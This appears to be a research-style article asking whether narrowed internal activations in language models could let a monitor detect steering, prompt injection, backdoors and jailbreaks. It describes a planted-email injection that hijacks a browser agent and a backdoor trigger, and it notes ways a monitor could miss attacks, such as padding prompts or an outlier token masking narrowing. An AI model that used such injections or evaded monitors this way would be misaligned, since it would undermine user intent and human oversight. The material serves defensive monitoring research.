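# Reduced representational diversity as a sign that a language model is being steered

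## The hypothesis and its premises

A large language model is a program that continues text. It turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers, transforms those numbers many times, and produces the next piece of text from the result. The hypothesis of reduced representational diversity is that these internal numbers vary in fewer independent ways than usual when somebody manipulates the model. According to the hypothesis, this narrowing means that the model has stopped weighing alternatives, and a monitor could detect the manipulation by looking for it.

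The hypothesis is appealing because a monitor based on it might not need examples of every attack and would not depend on the model's own account of its reasoning. But it is still a conjecture. Its parts come from several areas of research with other aims, such as work on the geometry of attacked models and on the point at which a model settles on an answer. No published study appears to test the whole hypothesis, and the closest direct evidence partly counts against it.

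### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A model with eight billion parameters may have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both read a token's current vector and add their output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself. From here on, "activation" means the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer.

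Attention heads move information from the residual stream of one token to the residual streams of later ones, so only the last token's vector can draw on the entire input. This is why many studies measure activations there. After the final layer, the model multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

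An activation is a point in a space with thousands of axes, and a direction is usually a mixture of many axes. Some directions have a recognisable meaning. For example, moving an activation along one of them may make a refusal more likely. Representational diversity is the number of directions that a set of activations uses, together with how evenly it uses them (the next section gives the formulas). It is high for a cloud of points shaped like a ball and low for one shaped like a needle. The activations may come from all the tokens of one prompt (a token cloud) or from the last tokens of many prompts (a prompt cloud). A finding about one kind of cloud does not necessarily hold for the other, and a live monitor often has only one prompt available.

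OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example. An attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to find such exploits discovered this one in internal testing.

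The user's request and the attacker's email are tokens in one sequence, and attention heads can carry information from both into the residual stream at the last token. If the hypothesis is right, the activations span fewer directions as the injected instruction takes over and whatever encoded the out-of-office reply fades. The opposite guess is just as reasonable, since a model that represents two tasks might need more directions than a model that represents one.

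### How steering reaches the activations

Steering here means any outside influence meant to push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, whether through text, training or edits to its activations. Five kinds of steering are relevant to the hypothesis.

Activation steering is the most direct way to steer a model. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer, so that an activation v becomes v + m·d, where d is the steering vector and m is its strength. A common way to compute d is to take two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the mean last-token activation of one set from that of the other. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used this method to push Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from personas such as psychopathy and narcissism.

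In prompt injection, the method in the email case, a third party hides an instruction in text that the model will read on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens it to phishing and gives the example of an apartment listing with hidden text that gets the agent to recommend it regardless of what the user wanted. The model processes the hidden instruction through the same embedding and attention as every other word.

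Backdoor training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a harmless backdoor in which a three-word Latin phrase switches a model's output from English to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger into the last token's residual stream, and no single head supplies more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last layer's MLP, which accounts for about 63% of the effect, turns it into French. Through many of the layers in between, a classifier that recognises French from activations labels the triggered text as English, yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers prevents the switch.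 A strong steering signal can therefore pass through layers where a classifier for the output it will produce does not detect it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The many-shot variety fills the context with dozens or hundreds of examples of the unwanted behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues treat such examples as accumulating evidence for a concept, and a steering vector as a change in the model's prior inclination towards it. Their equation for the log odds of the unwanted behaviour is

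log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering vector, b is the starting inclination, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with behaviour that the fit had not used.

Persuasion is the hardest kind of steering to define, because a good argument should change a model's answer. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) distinguish evidence, which changes the facts relevant to a conclusion, from pressure, which adds a request for that conclusion but no relevant fact. For example, a laboratory result may bear on whether a patient should receive antibiotics, but a manager's wish for a certain answer does not. Of the two, only pressure counts as steering here. It includes repeating an identical assertion in a prompt without new support, which *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) examines.

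Only activation steering writes to the residual stream from outside. When the steering is done through text, any narrowing of the activations must come from the model's ordinary processing of words, so a researcher must rule out that harmless text of the same length, topic or repetitiveness would have narrowed them just as much.

### Three premises

The hypothesis needs all of the following to hold.

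1. Concentration: steering concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions.
2. Deliberation: activations that occupy fewer directions mean that the model is weighing fewer alternatives.
3. Specificity: the concentration is specific enough to steering that a monitor can infer the cause from the sign.

The concentration premise is an empirical claim that needs testing. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) measured prompt clouds under prompt injection and backdoor training. Attacked clouds generally had fewer loops, which fits a simpler structure, but their points lay further apart. Injections that the model refused sat in a compressed region, whereas those it carried out were more dispersed than clean prompts. Fay and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for attacks in general.

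The variety of a model's text is no more reliable a sign of steering. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strong steering in one direction cut a Qwen model's ratio of distinct words to all words to 0.46 of its normal level. Equally strong steering in the opposite direction left it at 0.94, and a Llama model's steered text was more varied than its unsteered text. These figures describe text rather than activations, but they show that steering does not necessarily reduce variety.

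The deliberation premise links the geometry of a model's activations to its behaviour, and it could be false even if every attack made the activations less diverse. Two rival answers can lie at opposite ends of one direction, so a model could in principle consider both with very little diversity in its activations.

Specificity is the premise a monitor depends on, and it does not follow from concentration. Experiments on steering estimate how often activations narrow given that someone is manipulating the model. A monitor needs the reverse, the probability of manipulation given that the activations have narrowed. Bayes' rule connects the two:

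odds of steering after seeing narrowing = odds of steering beforehand × (rate of narrowing when steered ÷ rate of narrowing when not steered)

Suppose narrowing appears in 90% of steered prompts and 10% of ordinary ones, and attackers steer one prompt in a thousand. Among 100,000 prompts, 90 of the 100 steered ones show narrowing, and so do 9,990 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. A prompt that shows narrowing then has less than a 1% chance of being an attack. For that chance to reach 50%, the rate of narrowing among ordinary prompts would have to fall to about 0.09%. That rate can only be measured on ordinary traffic. Transformers also narrow their activations for several architectural and training reasons unrelated to attacks.

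### What losing deliberation could mean

Deliberation here means keeping several possible answers or goals under consideration and choosing between them based on the evidence. There are at least three ways to measure its loss.

The most natural reading is that the answer stops responding to counter-evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure close to this. A separate model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly a piece of reasoning favoured a conclusion at its start and at its end, and the researchers regressed the change on the starting value. If a reasoner follows Bayes' rule, its present belief cannot predict which way it will revise next, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that views harden in the direction they started, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They found it widely across model families, on event forecasts,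 value-laden debates and reviews of academic papers. No attacker was involved, so by this measure ordinary reasoning already shows some of the symptom.

Steered models, by contrast, may still respond to evidence. Bigelow and colleagues' equation adds the steering term to the evidence term. When a steering vector pushed against a persona, the model still adopted the persona after seeing examples of it, but it needed more of them. This pattern holds for moderate steering strengths and breaks down for very large vectors. Strong steering can still make a model look insensitive to evidence, because probabilities change little near 100%. Contrary evidence worth one unit of log odds lowers a probability of 73% to 50%, but lowers 99.3% only to 98.2%, so log odds are the safer scale for this test.

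Another reading is that competing answers disappear in early layers. Researchers usually test this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activation to show which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there. On normal text, early layers tend to give diffuse predictions that later layers narrow, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The narrowing can be abrupt. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tracked how four models ranked the options in multiple-choice questions from layer to layer. In a Qwen model, the ranking settled at layer 25 on all four question sets, and on one set accuracy jumped at that layer from 0.26, about chance, to 0.87. In a Llama model, it settled at layer 18 on three sets and at layer 23 on the fourth. These were ordinary exam questions, so a sudden loss of competing answers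 is not in itself a sign of tampering.

It is also uncertain whether the rivals were competing at all before that layer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the logit lens reveals information present in an activation, which need not be what later layers use. Chance-level accuracy in the early layers could mean that the rivals were still competing, or that the answer was already present in a form the unembedding matrix cannot decode. The hidden Latin trigger makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

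Researchers can ask the same question about text instead of layers when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that such reasoning typically crosses a sharp boundary, often within a single step, after which further steps don't change the probability of the final answer. The agents in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) switched their preferred action six times on average before it became stable, and about half of the reasoning came afterwards. Counting these switches is probably the closest anyone has come to counting the alternatives a model is considering, but it requires knowing the model's actual preference at each point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that an answer a researcher can decode early may not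 be the one the model favours at that point.

The easiest test is to ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this by grouping answers by meaning and taking the entropy of the group sizes. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), with five samples per question on a benchmark of common misconceptions, it averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Five answers with five different meanings would score about 1.6 in natural logarithms, so the model repeated its mistakes almost as uniformly as its correct answers, with nobody steering it. Agreement can also come from a bias about option labels. In the tests in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), two GPT-4.1 models chose the option labelled D too rarely, whatever answer it held. An operator can also force agreement by making sampling less random, which doesn't change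 the activations for a given prompt.

These readings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until a group of simulated peers agreed on Jacob Palis. Judged by repeated sampling, the model had nothing left to deliberate about, but misleading context easily changed its answers.

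The length of the written reasoning can also mislead. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could read a model's decision to call a tool from its activations, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens. Steering along the direction they used to read the decision flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. It also made the written reasoning longer, and much of that reasoning rationalised the new choice.

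Persuasion fits the counter-evidence reading especially badly. A model that gives in to its peers has responded too readily to its context, so the switch alone cannot show that it has become rigid. Guo and Cui's design does not settle whether it has, because their evidence and their pressure always favour the same conclusion. A proper test would first persuade the model, then give it good evidence for its original answer and measure how far it moves back.

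## How representational diversity is measured

To test the concentration premise, a researcher has to choose a formula that counts directions and a set of activations to apply it to. Either choice can change the result, including whether diversity appears to rise or fall. The names of the measures are also ambiguous, because authors use "effective rank" for at least three formulas and "entropy" for properties of different objects.

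### Counting directions

Most of the formulas start from a matrix X with one activation per row. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, gives 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, finds perpendicular directions that describe this cloud of points, starting with the one along which the points extend furthest. Each direction i has a singular value σᵢ, and σᵢ² is the sum of the points' squared extents along it. If the researcher first subtracts the mean activation from every row, σᵢ² divided by the number of points is the variance in that direction. Dividing each square by the total gives the direction's share:

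pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Algebraic rank is the number of singular values above zero. It is too crude for real activations because a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as a direction with half of it. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) also point out in *RankMe* that rounding errors alone can change the count dramatically. Counting only singular values above a small threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold chosen.

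Effective rank is a softer count:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is largest when all of them are equal. If K directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is exactly K. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) proves that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the algebraic rank, and that rotating or rescaling the whole cloud does not change it. The paper gives the example of two highly correlated variables, which have an algebraic rank of 2 but an effective rank only slightly above 1.

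The participation ratio uses squared shares instead of logarithms:

participation ratio = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴ = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The participation ratio is 1/Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of direction i. The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two independent random draws pick the same direction, if each direction's probability equals its share. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank of the same shares. The two are equal when all the non-zero shares are equal.

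Two more measures are computed from the same shares. Matrix-based entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the logarithm of the effective rank. Anisotropy is p₁, the share of the top direction. It is close to 1 when a single direction dominates and equals 1/K when the total is split equally among K directions.

*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) places these measures in one family, the Rényi entropies, which differ in how much weight they give to the largest shares. Effective rank gives them the least extra weight, the participation ratio gives more, and the last member, 1/p₁, depends only on the top direction. The measures can differ widely on real data. For 617,180 people's scores on 30 personality traits, Del Giudice obtained an effective rank of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8 and a 1/p₁ of 4.4.

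For example, if four shares are each 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, so the effective rank is 4. The participation ratio is 1/(4 × 0.0625), which is also 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.94, so the effective rank is e^0.94, or about 2.56. The participation ratio is 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.92. The table adds two more clouds.

| Measure | 0.25 four times | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 twice | 0.8 once, 0.01 twenty times |
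|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Effective rank (squared singular values) | 4 | 2.56 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Effective rank (unsquared singular values) | 4 | 3.58 | 2 | 14.7 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.92 | 2 | 1.56 |
| Matrix-based entropy, natural logarithm | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Share of the top direction | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

If steering turned the third cloud into the fourth, the top direction's share of the total would grow from half to four fifths, and the rest would be spread over twenty other directions instead of one. The participation ratio would fall from 2 to 1.56, while the effective rank would rise from 2 to 3. Two researchers could therefore correctly report opposite effects, that steering had narrowed the activations if they used the participation ratio or widened them if they used the effective rank.

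### Squared and unsquared singular values

The table has two rows for effective rank because researchers calculate it in two ways, with and without squaring the singular values. Roy and Vetterli divided each singular value by the sum of the singular values, without squaring, and so did Garrido and colleagues, who named their version RankMe. Squaring increases the weight of large directions relative to small ones, so the unsquared version gives a higher count unless all the non-zero shares are equal. For the fourth cloud, the unsquared count is nearly five times the squared one.

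A measure's name does not show which version a paper used. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, keeps the name RankMe but applies the measure to the variances, which are squares. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024) uses squares, but first scales every vector to length one, which removes differences in length. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports an unsquared and a squared version side by side, with both formulas. If a study does not specify how it computed a measure, readers can compare its numbers with each other but not with another study's.

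### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

These formulas all describe a cloud by straight directions, but a cloud can curve. Points spread evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, so their effective rank is 2, even though the angle alone locates each point. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud locally, which is 1 for the circle.

The usual estimators work from the distances between neighbouring points. If points lie evenly around a given point in d dimensions, the number within distance r grows as r to the power d. In one dimension, the second-nearest neighbour is often much further away than the nearest. In many dimensions, most of the nearby space lies close to the edge of the neighbourhood, so the two distances are nearly equal. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. Under the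 even-density assumption, the probability that μ exceeds some value m is m^(−d), and the best-fitting dimension for n points is

d = n / Σ ln μᵢ

The TwoNN estimator calculates the intrinsic dimension d of a set of representations from the ratio between each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.02 in forty, so the difference between an estimate of 10 and one of 40 depends on differences of a few per cent between distances. GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN, compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th, so a researcher can vary the size of the neighbourhood.

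Intrinsic dimension can be higher or lower than the linear counts. Del Giudice describes a solid ellipsoid whose intrinsic dimension is 3 but whose effective rank is 1.5, because most of its variance lies along one axis. In language-model activations, the intrinsic dimension is the lower of the two. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026) estimated that the cloud of token activations from a single text has a local dimension of about 10, while its linear dimension appeared to be about 60. They take this as a sign that the cloud is strongly curved.

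Stretching a cloud of activations along one direction lowers its effective rank but in principle does not change its intrinsic dimension. If steering only stretches activations towards a target, linear measures such as effective rank may show a narrowing that nearest-neighbour estimators of intrinsic dimension miss.

### Other quantities called entropy

Matrix-based entropy describes a set of activations. Predictive entropy describes the model's uncertainty about one token:

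predictive entropy = −Σ P(v) ln P(v)

Here P(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v in its vocabulary being the next token. Researchers compute this entropy at the output, or at a middle layer by decoding the activation with the logit lens or a trained version of it, the tuned lens. Attention entropy applies the same formula to the weights an attention head gives to earlier tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) averages attention entropy over tokens to get a mixing score, which it distinguishes from matrix-based entropy.

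Effective rank and predictive entropy can change independently. Doubling every vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies leaves the effective rank of those vectors unchanged. It also doubles every logit, which sharpens the next-token distribution and lowers the predictive entropy.

Researchers disagree about whether geometry and uncertainty move together in practice. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that prompts with a higher intrinsic dimension tended to be harder for the model to predict, in all four models they tested. They also derive a link for an idealised case. If a model's predictions are spread evenly over all possible distributions on D tokens, the mean predictive entropy is about ln D − 0.42, so it rises with D. Pedashenko and colleagues also found a correlation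 between intrinsic dimension and prediction error, but it nearly vanished once they controlled for text length. They argue that intrinsic dimension depends only on how the activations lie relative to each other, while predictive entropy also depends on how many vocabulary vectors lie nearby.

Length cannot be the whole explanation for the disagreement, since Viswanathan and colleagues cut every prompt to 1,024 tokens. The two groups also used different estimators, models and collections of text, any of which could matter. The link is uneven even within Viswanathan and colleagues' results. Around layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, prompts with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher predictive entropy, meaning less certain predictions, as decoded by the tuned lens (a correlation of about −0.5). This is the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis.

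### Which activations to measure

Every measure above needs a cloud of points, and studies build the cloud in different ways.

A token cloud, made from all the tokens of one prompt, is the most practical choice for a monitor. But its spread reflects the variety of the text as well as what the model does with it. With the planted email, for example, the cloud may widen because the prompt now covers two subjects. An injection adds points to the cloud and can change the points after it, but not the earlier ones, because attention carries information only to later tokens.

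A prompt cloud is the set of a model's last-token representations for many prompts, and its spread depends on which prompts the researcher collected. Ten thousand variations on one attack would probably form a narrower cloud than ten thousand unrelated web pages, even if the attack had no effect on the model. A fair comparison needs clean prompts that are as similar to each other as the attacks are.

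A researcher can also collect the activations at successive steps of one generated answer. These show how the model's representations change during generation, but they also depend on the text, so the activations for a repetitive answer will tend to return to the same region.

Researchers can measure diversity by having the model answer one prompt many times and comparing activations across the runs. This method comes closest to the everyday idea of considering alternatives. At the last token of the prompt, every run has the same activation, so diversity there is always zero. Activations differ only after the runs have produced different words, and those differences partly reflect random sampling.

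### The shuffling reversal

Results for scrambled text depend heavily on the choice of cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues took 2,244 prompts from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and shuffled each one to destroy its grammar and meaning while keeping the same words. This raised the intrinsic dimension of the token clouds in Llama 3 8B. For one prompt, they shuffled progressively smaller blocks, down to single tokens, and the peak in intrinsic dimension in the early-to-middle layers grew as the blocks got smaller. Replacing even 10% of the words in Wikipedia text with random ones also raised the dimension measurably.

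In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) sampled 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile. In five models, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of sets of 10,000 last-token activations, one per sequence, at each layer. The dimension rose to a clear peak on normal text, between layers 6 and 20 in most models, but stayed low at every layer on shuffled text.

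Viswanathan and colleagues ran a simplified version of the prompt-cloud test on Llama with their own collection of text. Shuffling again lowered the peak in the prompt cloud and raised it in the token cloud, so differences in models and texts do not explain the contradiction.

The researchers' explanation for the token cloud is plausible. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, and earlier work suggests that representations with shared meaning occupy fewer dimensions. Shuffling breaks the connections between tokens, so their activations vary more freely. For the prompt cloud, the researchers note that unrelated prompts share little meaning to begin with, which raises the dimension. But they attribute the fall in dimension after shuffling to a further loss of shared meaning. It is hard to see why the same loss should raise the dimension in one cloud and lower it in the other.

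Cheng and colleagues' interpretation fits the prompt cloud better. They attribute the peak to linguistic processing. A model that reads normal text extracts grammar and meaning, and prompts can differ in many such respects. Scrambled text offers little to extract, so the prompts differ in fewer ways. Two other results support this interpretation. The peak grew during the training of a Pythia model, and classifiers that predict grammatical and semantic properties from the activations came close to their best accuracy around the same layers.

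The typical values also differ. Viswanathan and colleagues report around 10 for token clouds and around 40 for prompt clouds. Cheng and colleagues say only that their values are on the order of 10, far below the models' 4,096 coordinates, so 40 is best treated as a rough figure. Pedashenko and colleagues provide independent support for the token-cloud figure. They found that well-formed texts mostly fall between 5 and 15, with scientific writing at about 8 and fiction and opinion at up to 10.5. A drop of two dimensions after an attack would therefore be no larger than the difference between fiction and scientific writing.

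Because of this reversal, the same disturbance can look like a gain or a loss of diversity. If an attack contained garbled text, a study of token clouds might report a widening while a study of prompt clouds reported a narrowing, and both results could describe the same model behavior.

### Estimation traps

#### Centring and scaling

Subtracting the mean activation before computing the shares can greatly change the result. Suppose a cloud of activations has a variance of 1 in each of four directions, and its mean lies 3 units from the origin along one of them. With centring, the effective rank and the participation ratio are both 4. Without centring, the mean's squared distance from the origin, 9, is added to the variance along that direction, so the four values become 10, 1, 1 and 1. The effective rank then drops to 2.2 and the participation ratio to 1.6, although the points are no closer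 together.

Papers also differ on whether to centre activations. Li and colleagues assume centred activations, Garrido and colleagues use the raw matrix, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give a formula with no centring step. The choice is critical for activation steering because adding one fixed vector to every activation at a layer moves the mean but leaves all distances between points unchanged. At that layer, centred measures and intrinsic dimension therefore stay the same, but an uncentred effective rank can fall sharply.

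Some researchers also rescale each coordinate to unit variance, as *LAYERSCOPE* does for its squared version. Rescaling stops a few very large coordinates from dominating, but it gives equal weight to coordinates that hardly vary and may carry mostly noise. Del Giudice advises authors to always state which version they used.

#### The number of points

A set of n points has an algebraic rank of at most n, or n − 1 after centring, however many coordinates each point has. Twenty tokens, for example, can vary in at most 19 directions around their mean. Effective rank and the participation ratio cannot exceed this limit either, and small samples make both estimates too low even when they are well below it. This happens because chance makes the large variances look larger and the small ones smaller, so the variance appears less evenly spread across directions than it is.

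For independent, normally distributed points with a mean of zero, the size of the error in the participation ratio (PR) follows a simple approximation:

1 / measured PR ≈ 1 / true PR + 1 / n

If the true value is 40, the measured value is about 13 with 20 points, 33 with 200 and 38 with 1,000. The formula is only a guide because tokens in a text are not independent, but an attacker who adds 180 tokens to a 20-token request could more than double the measured diversity without changing the underlying geometry.

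Noise can bias the estimate upward instead. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures clouds in which each point is an average over several contexts. Errors in these averages spread about equally over all directions, which inflates the participation ratio. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and keeps only the structure that both share. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a participation ratio corrected for small samples and noise, and report that it stays stable as the sample size changes, including on activations from a large language model.

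Many studies avoid the problem by using a lot of data. For example, Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 samples, and Li and colleagues used 15,000 sequences. A monitor that checks one prompt at a time cannot do this.

#### Prompt length

Nearest-neighbour estimators need many points as well. Pedashenko and colleagues left out texts of fewer than 150 tokens because the estimates varied too much, and Viswanathan and colleagues consider their estimates reliable from about 500 tokens. Many everyday requests are much shorter. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise malicious prompts from their intrinsic dimension, and it was generally less accurate on shorter prompts.

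The same formula also measures longer texts at a finer scale, because each token's nearest neighbours tend to be closer. Cutting all prompts to the same number of tokens, as Viswanathan and colleagues did, removes this difference, but with prompt injection it may also remove the injected text.

#### Neighbourhood size

Noise can hide the real shape of a cloud at very short distances, and the cloud's curvature distorts the estimate at long distances. The standard solution is to try several neighbourhood sizes and look for a range in which the estimate stays about the same. Cheng and colleagues usually used the ratio between the distances to the 64th and 32nd neighbours, and found that halving or doubling these numbers changed little. Viswanathan and colleagues, with about a tenth as many points, used the fourth and second neighbours. Their checks suggest that the even-density assumption holds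 for roughly the 20 nearest tokens.

The best neighbourhood size may depend on the text. For Llama on the book collection, Cheng and colleagues used a neighbourhood four times as large for shuffled text as for normal text. On Wikipedia, the neighbourhood they used for shuffled text was a quarter of the size of the one for normal text. Anyone comparing steered with unsteered activations should check whether the result holds when both use the same neighbourhood size.

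The choice of estimator can affect the sign of a correlation. Viswanathan and colleagues collected results on whether intrinsic dimension rises with surprisal, which is higher when the probability the model gave the actual next tokens is lower. The correlation was about 0.7 in the token clouds of OPT-6.7B. For the same model's prompt clouds, earlier work had found 0.51 with one estimator and 0.13 with TwoNN. Cheng and colleagues used larger neighbourhoods and compared several models and text collections. They found a correlation of −0.46, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

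#### A single outlier token

One token can determine every linear measure of a token cloud. In many models the first token carries a massive activation, a coordinate of extreme size that hardly depends on the input. Let M be the squared length of that token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the outlier. The proof is short. No direction can capture more of the cloud than the top one, and the outlier's own direction already captures all of M and a fraction α of R. The share of the top direction is therefore at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

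Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's vector is a thousand times as long as each of the others. Then M is about a thousand times R, the top direction has at least 99.9% of the total, and the participation ratio cannot exceed about 1.002. The ratio would be almost the same whether the other 999 vectors spread over hundreds of directions or lay on one line, so an attack that narrowed them would go undetected. Anything that shortened the first vector would look like a large gain in diversity.

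Centring does not remove the outlier's effect, because one token in a thousand hardly moves the mean. A researcher can leave the token out, scale all vectors to the same length, or use a nearest-neighbour estimator, in which the outlier contributes only one ratio in a thousand. Prompt clouds usually avoid the problem because they contain only last tokens. But delimiters such as punctuation marks can also have massive activations, so prompts that end in one may still be affected.

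## Collapse within a normal forward pass

On ordinary, harmless text, the token representations in the middle layers of many language models have an effective rank close to 1. A monitor that treated low diversity as a sign of steering would therefore flag nearly every prompt. Attention by itself tends to make all token representations alike, which is known as rank collapse, but the design of real models mostly prevents this. Most of the measured compression comes from one very large activation at the first token.

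### Rank collapse

For each token, an attention head computes weights over the tokens it can read. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The head applies the same linear transformation to every token's vector and outputs the weighted average of the results. Averaging brings values closer together. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each token's new value is 0.6 times its own value plus 0.4 times the other's. After one layer the values are 4 and 6, and after two layers they are 4.8 and 5.2.

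Attention can collapse faster than this, because the weights themselves depend on the tokens. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, studied networks made of attention layers alone. They took the matrix of activations, subtracted the single vector that best approximates all its rows, and tracked the size of what was left, the residual. For one attention head they proved that

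residual after a layer ≤ (4β / √d) × (residual before the layer)³

where β limits the size of the head's weight matrices and d is the dimension of its queries and keys, the vectors it compares to set the attention weights. The cube appears because similar tokens produce similar attention weights, so every token receives nearly the same average. If the constant in front is 1, a residual of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer and 0.002 after two. The proof guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and inputs, but in the experiments it was much more widespread.

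Real transformers avoid this collapse mainly through skip connections, which add each layer's output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. In the example above, the values 0 and 10 would become 4 (0 + 4) and 16 (10 + 6). The gap grows from 10 to 12, but relative to the average it shrinks by 40%, compared with 80% without skip connections. Feed-forward layers can also slow the collapse. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three trained models (BERT, Albert and XLNet) and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, all three collapsed within a few layers. The feed-forward layers did not seem to help in that test, but removing the skip connections gave them inputs unlike those they were trained on.

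According to the review *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), pure attention collapses even when each token can read only some of the others, as long as every token can read one common token, directly or indirectly. In a language model, the first token is always such a token. The review also says that layer normalisation, which rescales each activation, slows the collapse, whereas Dong and colleagues had concluded that it plays no role. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) shows that skip connections usually preserve rank but can fail to when weights are near zero. It also describes a separate collapse "in width", which happens inside a single attention layer as the context gets longer. For untrained networks, *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives how strong the skip connections and how large the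 initial weights should be.

A working model must keep its token representations distinct enough to predict text, so a sharp drop in their entropy in the middle layers is more likely caused by a few very large activations than by the tokens becoming too similar.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a coordinate of an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one LLaMA2-7B example, the largest coordinate was 2,622 and the median 0.2, and at most four of about 40,000 coordinates qualified. Massive coordinates always occur in the same one or two positions of the vector and on very few tokens. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has them. In Mistral-7B, so do other delimiters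 and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

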